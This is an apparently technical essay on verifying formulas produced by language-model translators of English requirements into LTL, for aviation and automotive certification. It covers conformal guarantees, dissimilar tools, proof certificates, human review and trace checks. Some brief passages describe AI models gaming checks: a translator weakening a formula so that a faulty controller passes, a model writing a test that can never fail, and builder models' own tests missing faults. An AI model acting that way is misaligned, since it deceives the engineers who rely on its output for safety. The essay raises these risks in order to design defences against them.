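ConformalNL2LTL (Wang, Sundarsingh, Deshmukh and Kantaros, 2025) translates instructions for robots into LTL with a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a success rate, such as 95%, and the translator builds the formula piece by piece by asking a language model a series of questions. If the model is sufficiently certain of one answer, the translator continues. Otherwise, the translator asks for help.

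The method behind it, conformal prediction, works for any model, however opaque. In a simplified version with one question per sentence, it goes like this:

1. The team collects 99 example sentences with correct formulas.
2. For each example, it records how doubtful the model was about the correct formula, as a number that is higher for more doubt.
3. It sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold.
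4. For a new sentence, the translator keeps every candidate formula whose number is no higher than the threshold. If exactly one remains, it returns that formula, and otherwise it asks.

If the new sentence comes from the same source as the examples, the number for its correct formula is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the translator keeps the correct formula. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model leads to a high threshold, many remaining candidates and a lot of questions.

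The guarantee covers the whole process, including the engineer who chooses among the candidate translations. If the engineer picks the wrong one, the translation will be wrong despite the guarantee. "Correct" here means equivalent to the reference formulas in the examples, including any errors the experts made in them.

The 95% is an average over all sentences. A translator that is right on 99% of ordinary requirements and 60% of those with "unless" would still reach 95% if only one requirement in ten contained "unless". The 95% is also an average over the possible sets of examples. With 99 examples, about one team in 40 would collect a set that gives a true success rate below 90%. Neither limitation matters much for a robot that fetches objects in a warehouse, but an engineer on a braking project has to know whether the translator makes more errors on sentences with "unless".

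For a project with 400 requirements, a 95% success rate would mean about 20 wrong formulas. To promise 99.9%, the team would need at least 999 examples, because a smaller set has no rank high enough to serve as the threshold. With exactly 999, the most doubtful example sets the threshold, so a single example that the model got badly wrong would make the translator refer almost every sentence to the engineers, who would then be choosing nearly every formula themselves.

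## Checking the output instead of qualifying the translator

On most projects, showing that a translator's output can go unchecked takes more work than reading the formulas it produces. When aviation teams cannot or do not want to qualify a generator, they can instead verify everything it produces, partly with other tools. For a specification translator, the hard part is finding a check that does not repeat the translator's own mistakes.

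### A qualified tool behind an unqualified one

FAQ D.7 in DO-330 explains how an applicant might use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) works through several such arrangements. The applicant's team lists the objectives that DO-178C sets for the generated item and decides which of them the qualified checker can satisfy. People or other tools have to cover the rest.

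According to Pothon, checking the output has worked for generators that produce configuration files and databases, because someone can define in advance exactly what such a file should contain. Checking source code generated from design models usually takes several tools and some manual reviews.

A formula is short, but it resembles the source code more than the configuration file. The weak formula alarm → (brake W clear) passes the automatic checks on syntax, signal names and traceability. Those checks can't satisfy the remaining objective, that the formula complies with the English sentence.

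FAQ D.7 also warns about common-cause errors, which a tool and its check share, so that the check misses them. It describes two ways to avoid them, and allows others:

- **Independent development.** Different people develop the checker in a separate process. They may work for the same company, but the applicant may need more development records than usual to show that they worked independently.
- **A different technical approach.** The checker reaches its verdict by another route, as in algebra. A student who solves 3x + 5 = 20 by rearranging it can check the answer by putting x = 5 back into the equation. A mistake in the rearranging will not recur in the check.

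Pothon adds that the two tools must not share components such as code libraries. He also doubts whether two tools written in the same programming language are dissimilar, since they rely on the same compiler or interpreter.

### Fewer objectives and less credit

A code generator for Level A software normally needs TQL-1. In Pothon's main example, the generator stays unqualified. A second generator produces code from the same design model, and a program compares the two versions. Pothon treats the second generator and the comparison program as one verification tool because neither verifies anything alone. The combined tool can miss an error but cannot insert one, so it needs only TQL-5, which has far fewer objectives.

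This works only if the team claims no credit beyond the objectives the combined tool verifies directly. In his guide to DO-330, Pothon gives the example of a tool that checks source code against a coding standard. The team can claim credit only for that objective.

The team also gives up some testing credit. Under FAQ D.8, an applicant with a qualified generator may claim credit for some of the tests of the generated code, because qualifying the generator includes similar tests on representative models. Nobody runs those tests for an unqualified generator, so the project has to do all its normal testing.

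This arrangement still requires a definition of correct output, even though it seems to solve the problem of training data and untraceable weights. A team could leave its translator unqualified at Level A, add a second translator and a program that compares formulas, and qualify that pair as a black box. But Pothon shows that a checker's operational requirements are at least as hard to write as a generator's. A generator's requirement might read "For model element M, the code shall be C", and the checker's would read "Report an error if the code for M is not exactly C". For a translator, C would be the correct formula for an English sentence, which nobody has defined. Pothon also points out that two matching versions of the code may both fail to comply with the requirements.

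Pothon considers the benefit of dissimilar tools generally very low, with one exception that matters for translators. If a tool's pass replaces other verification at Level A or B, a single tool needs TQL-4. He suggests that two dissimilar tools might each need only TQL-5, so the applicant would not have to show how they were developed. A team could apply this to two translators that feed a model checker if it could show that the translators do not share errors.

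All this is Pothon's own opinion. The Forum for Aeronautical Software could not agree on the subject and withdrew its proposed paper, although by 2020 the Forum listed a topic paper on dissimilar tools, FTP1018, among its references. Pothon advises applicants to present their reasoning to the authority as early as possible.

The general idea of a qualified checker is less controversial. *ASTERIOS Checker* describes a commercial system that uses a fairly complex engine to generate code for real-time applications. Its developers rely on a verification tool qualified under DO-330 and target software of the highest certification level.

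### Proofs that a small program can recheck

The strongest precedent comes from model checking. Model checkers usually give no evidence when they report that a program passes, but Kind 2, which checks control programs written in Lustre, can also produce a certificate that another program can use to confirm the result.

Suppose a braking controller contains two equations:

danger = not clear and (alarm or previous danger)

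brake = danger or pedal

The controller remembers an alarm until the obstacle has gone, and the driver can also brake with the pedal. The faithful formula G(alarm → (brake W clear)) requires braking whenever an alarm has come on and the obstacle has not gone since. That condition can have its own equation:

duty = not clear and (alarm or previous duty)

The model checker then has to prove that duty → brake is true at every step. It could try to show that this is true at step 0, and that whenever it is true at one step, it is also true at the next. The second part fails. Imagine a state in which duty is on, danger is off, and the vehicle brakes only because the driver is pressing the pedal. If the driver releases the pedal, duty stays on and the braking stops. The real controller can never get into this state, because duty and danger always switch together, but the property alone does not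 exclude it. The certificate supplies the missing fact:

φ = (duty → danger) and (duty → brake).

To confirm the result, a program only has to check three things:

1. φ is true at step 0, where every "previous" value is off.
2. If φ is true at one step, it is true at the next.
3. φ implies the property, duty → brake.

A complicated program may need a long search to find φ, but checking φ takes three small calculations. In general, the certificate is a pair (k, φ), where k is the number of consecutive steps at which the second check may assume that φ holds.

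Mebsout and Tinelli explain in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* that an SMT solver, a program that decides logical questions about numbers and other data, can do these calculations. However, solvers are also large and have bugs. Slides from the Topos Institute (2023) put one solver, cvc5, at about 300,000 lines of code and report that solvers disagree at their competition every year. Kind 2 therefore has cvc5 write a proof for each calculation, which a program called the LFSC checker then checks. The checker has about 5,500 lines of code, plus about 2,000 lines in its own proof language.

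Engineers then have to trust the small LFSC checker instead of two large programs, Kind 2 and cvc5. Developers can also change Kind 2 or cvc5 as often as they like, as long as the checker still accepts the proofs. A language model that changes every few months would benefit from the same arrangement.

*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), a study for NASA, investigated qualifying the proof checker under DO-330 instead of the model checker. The project also took the model checker, Kind 2, through a qualification, but NASA describes this as simulated, so the study does not show that an authority would accept either route.

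Checking the output still requires some trust in the larger programs. According to Kind 2's *Proof Certificates*, the proofs by default contain "holes", steps that the checker accepts without proof. An option makes the holes smaller, but it also makes the proofs far larger and slower to check. The slides *Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* claim only that certificates "partially address" DO-330's objectives.

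### Where the proof has to stop

Before Kind 2 proves anything, it translates the Lustre program into an internal logical form. Mebsout and Tinelli decided not to prove this translation correct, partly because every later change would mean redoing the proof. Instead, they translate the same program with a second tool, JKind, which a team at Rockwell Collins wrote independently in a different programming language. Kind 2 then proves that the two translations behave identically in everything that matters for the property being checked. They acknowledge that this gives some formal evidence that the translation is correct but does not guarantee it.

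Lustre has a defined meaning, so a stronger proof was possible in principle. The same proof is impossible for a specification translator because English sentences have no mathematically defined meaning.

If the engineers specify that the alarm is off at start-up, Kind 2 could certify that the controller with no connection to the brakes satisfies alarm → (brake W clear). The LFSC checker would correctly report "Valid LFSC proof!" Certificates can remove much of the need to trust the verifier, but checking that the formula matches the English sentence requires a different method.

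### An expert reads the formula

The most obvious check is the review that DO-333 already requires. It can catch every kind of error, but only if people can read formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested directly whether they can.

In one experiment, 62 adults saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can also express times and measurements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

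Participants got 45% right on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three answers. People familiar with formal methods did better, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, which is the dangerous kind of error. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

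These figures probably understate what a good reviewer can do. Most participants came from the general public, and only 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. They also had to work out what a specification implied for a whole game, whereas a reviewer can compare a formula with a sentence. But the tendency to accept is worrying, because a reviewer has even more reason to accept formulas from a translator that is usually right. EASA already warns that people may over-trust AI output.

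Siu and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Greenman and colleagues, who found that students and researchers who knew LTL often misunderstood "until" and "eventually", and sometimes ignored "always" operators or introduced them by accident. Participants made many mistakes when writing formulas from English but did well when translating formulas into English. This is reassuring because reviewers read formulas more than they write them. However, a reviewer who reads alarm → (brake W clear) and mentally adds the missing "always" will approve the formula.

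Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula was about things in the real world. A reviewer could therefore replace the signal names with letters, describe what the resulting formula, such as p → (q W r), requires, and then compare that description with the English sentence. This precaution takes almost no effort, but the evidence for it is indirect.

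The reviewer can catch errors more reliably by writing a formula before seeing the translator's. A program then checks whether the two are equivalent, and the reviewer investigates any difference. An engineer who writes G(alarm → (brake W clear)) from the sentence will learn from this check that the translator's formula is weaker. The reviewer and the translator can still make the same mistake, such as using the strong until, and the team no longer saves the drafting time. The team could reserve this method for Level A requirements and for sentences with words such as "until" and "unless", and review the other formulas as usual.

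### The author judges example traces

Reviewers can also look at what a formula allows without reading it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a paper on dangerous traffic situations, describes a tool called STL Debugger that generates examples from a formula. The user writes a formula, checks the examples against the intended meaning, and revises the formula where they differ. The researchers report that the tool helped them too, although they have a background in logic.

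For a translator, the examples should go to the person who wrote the requirement. That person knows what the sentence was meant to allow but may not know LTL. The choice of examples matters, because the three braking formulas all agree on an ordinary stop. A program can choose useful ones as follows:

1. It makes small changes to the translator's formula, such as adding or removing an "always" operator, replacing W with U, or replacing "and" with "or".
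2. For each changed formula that is not equivalent to the original, it finds a trace that one of them allows and the other forbids.
3. It describes the trace in plain words and asks the author whether the vehicle may behave like that.

For alarm → (brake W clear), two questions would be enough to settle both the "always" and the "until":

| Question for the author | Answer | Formulas that remain |
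|---|---|---|
| The alarm first comes on one step after start-up, and the vehicle never brakes. Is this acceptable? | No | Those with a G |
| The alarm comes on, the lorry never moves, and the vehicle brakes for ever. Is this acceptable? | Yes | Those with a W |

This check shares very little with the translator, because the program works from the definition of LTL and the author answers by remembering what they meant. Unlike the refusals described earlier, it can also expose an ambiguity that nobody had put on a list of suspicious words.

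This check misses errors that none of the changed formulas reflects. The author can also misread a description, particularly if a signal name is misleading. For example, the author may take *clear* to mean that the obstacle has gone, but the signal also switches on when the sensor loses sight of it. The author's answers could form part of the evidence for the review. If the team relies on them instead of reading the formula, the program that generates the traces could fail to reveal an error, so it would probably need qualification at TQL-5. Qualifying it is realistic because its required behavior is defined mathematically.

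### Translating the formula back into English

Some teams may prefer to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original requirement. Pothon describes the same idea for code generators as the "feedback method", in which a tool rebuilds the design model from the generated code and a checker compares the two models. No program can decide with certainty whether two English sentences mean the same thing, so a person has to compare the two versions of the requirement.

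If a language model translates the formula back into English, it may hide the error. Given alarm → (brake W clear), it could easily return "When the alarm is raised, the vehicle shall brake until the obstacle is cleared", because engineers usually write such requirements that way and almost never write a braking requirement that applies only at start-up. The sentence matches the original requirement, so the missing G goes unnoticed. The risk is greater if the model can see the original requirement while it writes.

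A program with fixed rules would return something clumsier, such as "If the alarm is on at step 0, the vehicle brakes from step 0 until the obstacle is cleared, or for ever if it is never cleared". A reader can hardly overlook "step 0", and the program shares nothing with the language model. However, Siu and colleagues also showed some specifications as indented English text and others as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between these forms and the raw formulas. Plain wording therefore does not guarantee understanding, and the fixed-rule text is best used together with example traces.

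Neither version is enough for certification credit by itself. A team that reviews only the text a program generates by fixed rules would have to qualify that program, much as Ansys qualifies the report generator for SCADE models.

### A second translator

The team can also give the requirement to a second translator and have a program compare the formulas. This takes little effort, and every disagreement means that at least one formula is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous. If the first translator drops the G in the braking formula and the second keeps it, an engineer will find the error in a minute.

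Comparing two translators' outputs misses errors when both return the same wrong formula. Laboratories train their models on much the same public text, so two models may both have learned to translate "until" as U. Pothon's strict standard for dissimilarity rules out even a shared code library, so two such models would hardly meet it. Suppose each translator gets 5% of 400 requirements wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about one requirement. If they share a weakness that affects 2% of requirements, they will agree on about eight wrong formulas. A team can estimate the rate of shared errors by counting the requirements in its reference set for which both translators return the same wrong formula.

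The closest recent evidence comes from software. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three services and compared tests by the language model that had written each program with tests from separate verifiers. A verifier that started without the builder's conversation found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using another provider's model as the verifier did not increase detection. Sion and April also cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently written versions of a program failed in correlated ways.

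The result supports starting the second translator in a new session, so that it never sees the first one's formula or explanation. It does not suggest that changing the provider would help much more, but the study was small and concerned faults in code. The finding may not apply to a shared misreading of an English sentence, because a new session does not change what the model learned in training.

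Agreement between two unqualified translators earns no credit. Pothon expresses this as "n x 0 = 0 for any n", where n is the number of unqualified tools. He mentions that authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified programs for simple jobs such as comparing two files, but those programs have a long history of use and an obvious definition of correct output.

The translator is better paired with an engineer who writes the requirement in FRETISH, which fixed rules convert into a formula. The two formulas then come from different technical approaches, as FAQ D.7 recommends. The engineer's sentence can still be wrong, for example if it omits the timing.

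### Tests from the English sentence

A test engineer can write vehicle tests from the English requirement without seeing the formula. The TD2 rating discussed under ISO 26262 relies on such tests, though an assessor might object that they examine the car rather than the formula.

The same engineer can avoid that objection by also writing the scenarios as traces and stating whether the requirement allows each one. A program then evaluates the translator's formula on every trace. For the braking requirement, the engineer might label the ordinary stop as allowed, missed braking three steps into the drive as forbidden, and braking for ever behind a parked lorry as allowed. The weak formula wrongly allows the missed braking, and the strong-until formula wrongly forbids braking behind the parked lorry. These errors show up even if the controller is perfect.

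The test engineer and the translator have only the sentence in common. If its wording misleads both, a wrong formula will pass the scenarios, so it helps if the engineer can ask the sentence's author what it means. The scenarios also cover only situations the engineer thought of. For example, an engineer who always starts the alarm at step 0 will not detect the missing G. If a language model writes the scenarios, they may reflect the translator's reading of the sentence, as happened in Seres's example of a test that could never fail.

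In an aviation project, the scenarios must come from the English system requirement, because normal DO-178C tests follow the software requirements, which may be the formulas themselves. The scenarios support the review of the formula but cannot replace it, because checking a few traces does not show what the formula means on all the others.

The table compares the checks on the braking example:

| Check | Finds the missing G | What it shares with the translator | Credit it could earn |
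|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads the formula | Usually, unless the reader adds the G mentally | The draft, if the reader sees it first | Full review of the formula |
| Expert writes a formula first | Yes, if the expert includes the G | The wording of the requirement | Full review, if an expert resolves every difference |
| Author judges traces | Yes, if the alarm starts late in one of them | Signal names and their definitions | Part of the review; the program may need TQL-5 |
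| Model translates back | Doubtful | Habits learned from similar text | None |
| Fixed rules translate back | Yes, if the reader notices "step 0" | Almost nothing | Part of the review; the program may need TQL-5 |
| Second translator | Only if it keeps the G | Habits learned from similar text | None while unqualified |
| Traces written from the English | Yes, if the alarm starts late in one of them | The wording of the requirement | Part of the review |

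A sensible combination would use checks with different weaknesses. Having the author judge traces goes well with an expert review, because the author knows the intent and the expert knows the logic. Adding a third and fourth language model helps much less.

### Keeping the language model outside the trusted part

Some designs from 2026 apply this division of labour to software. Their trusted part consists of the programs and people whose mistakes could let an error through. The language model is outside it, so nobody has to qualify the model, and updating the model does not invalidate earlier evidence about the checks.

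In the FORGE system of Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a language model drafts Java code from requirements. Conventional programs extract formal models from the code, and three established verifiers check them. One checks individual functions, another checks the behaviour of the whole state machine, and the third checks properties such as freedom from deadlock. Each failure becomes an instruction for the next draft. Wei and colleagues ran the system five times each on a ground robot, an underwater vehicle's safety controller and a chemical detector, and all 15 runs ended with fully verified code. All 30 attempts to generate verified code in a single pass failed, as did every run in which the model received only compiler errors.

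FORGE shows that an unreliable generator can help produce verified code. Users must instead trust the programs that extract the models, which work only for a restricted form of Java. The English requirements still need human work. Wei and colleagues wrote the structured requirements for the three systems themselves, between 23 and 81 for each, and describe this as a considerable effort. Developers never have to read the formal models, which is convenient, but they lose a chance to notice that the system is checking the wrong property.

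Sion and April's framework is more explicit about this weakness. They say verification can close the gap between a specification and a program, but not the gap between what people want and what the specification requires. They leave the second gap to a person, who approves a "Verification Contract" before any code exists. The contract lists falsifiable claims and the evidence each one needs, and leaves ambiguities as open questions. The verifier writes its first tests without seeing the program, and the builder sees counterexamples but never the tests.

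For a specification translator, a design on these lines could work as follows:

1. A test engineer writes allowed and forbidden traces from the English requirement.
2. The language model drafts a formula without seeing them.
3. Ordinary programs reject malformed formulas and unknown signals, and evaluate the formula on the traces.
4. The requirement's author answers questions about further traces that separate the formula from similar ones.
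5. An independent reviewer compares the formula with the sentence and with the author's answers, and approves or corrects it.
6. A model checker verifies the system and returns a certificate for a qualified proof checker.

Only step 2 uses the model. The programs in steps 3, 4 and 6 work on formulas and traces, so a team can write testable operational requirements for them.

If the team feeds back the missed-braking trace with the alarm at step 3, the translator might return a formula that covers alarms at steps 0 and 3 only. The team should therefore evaluate each new draft on all the traces, including some with the alarm at other steps that the team withholds from the model.

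Results from the model checker in step 6 should never go straight back to the translator. In FORGE, a failed verification leads to new code. If it led to a new formula instead, the translator could make a faulty controller pass by removing the G. An engineer has to look at each counterexample first and decide whether the controller or the formula is wrong. Any changed formula has to go through steps 3 to 5 again.
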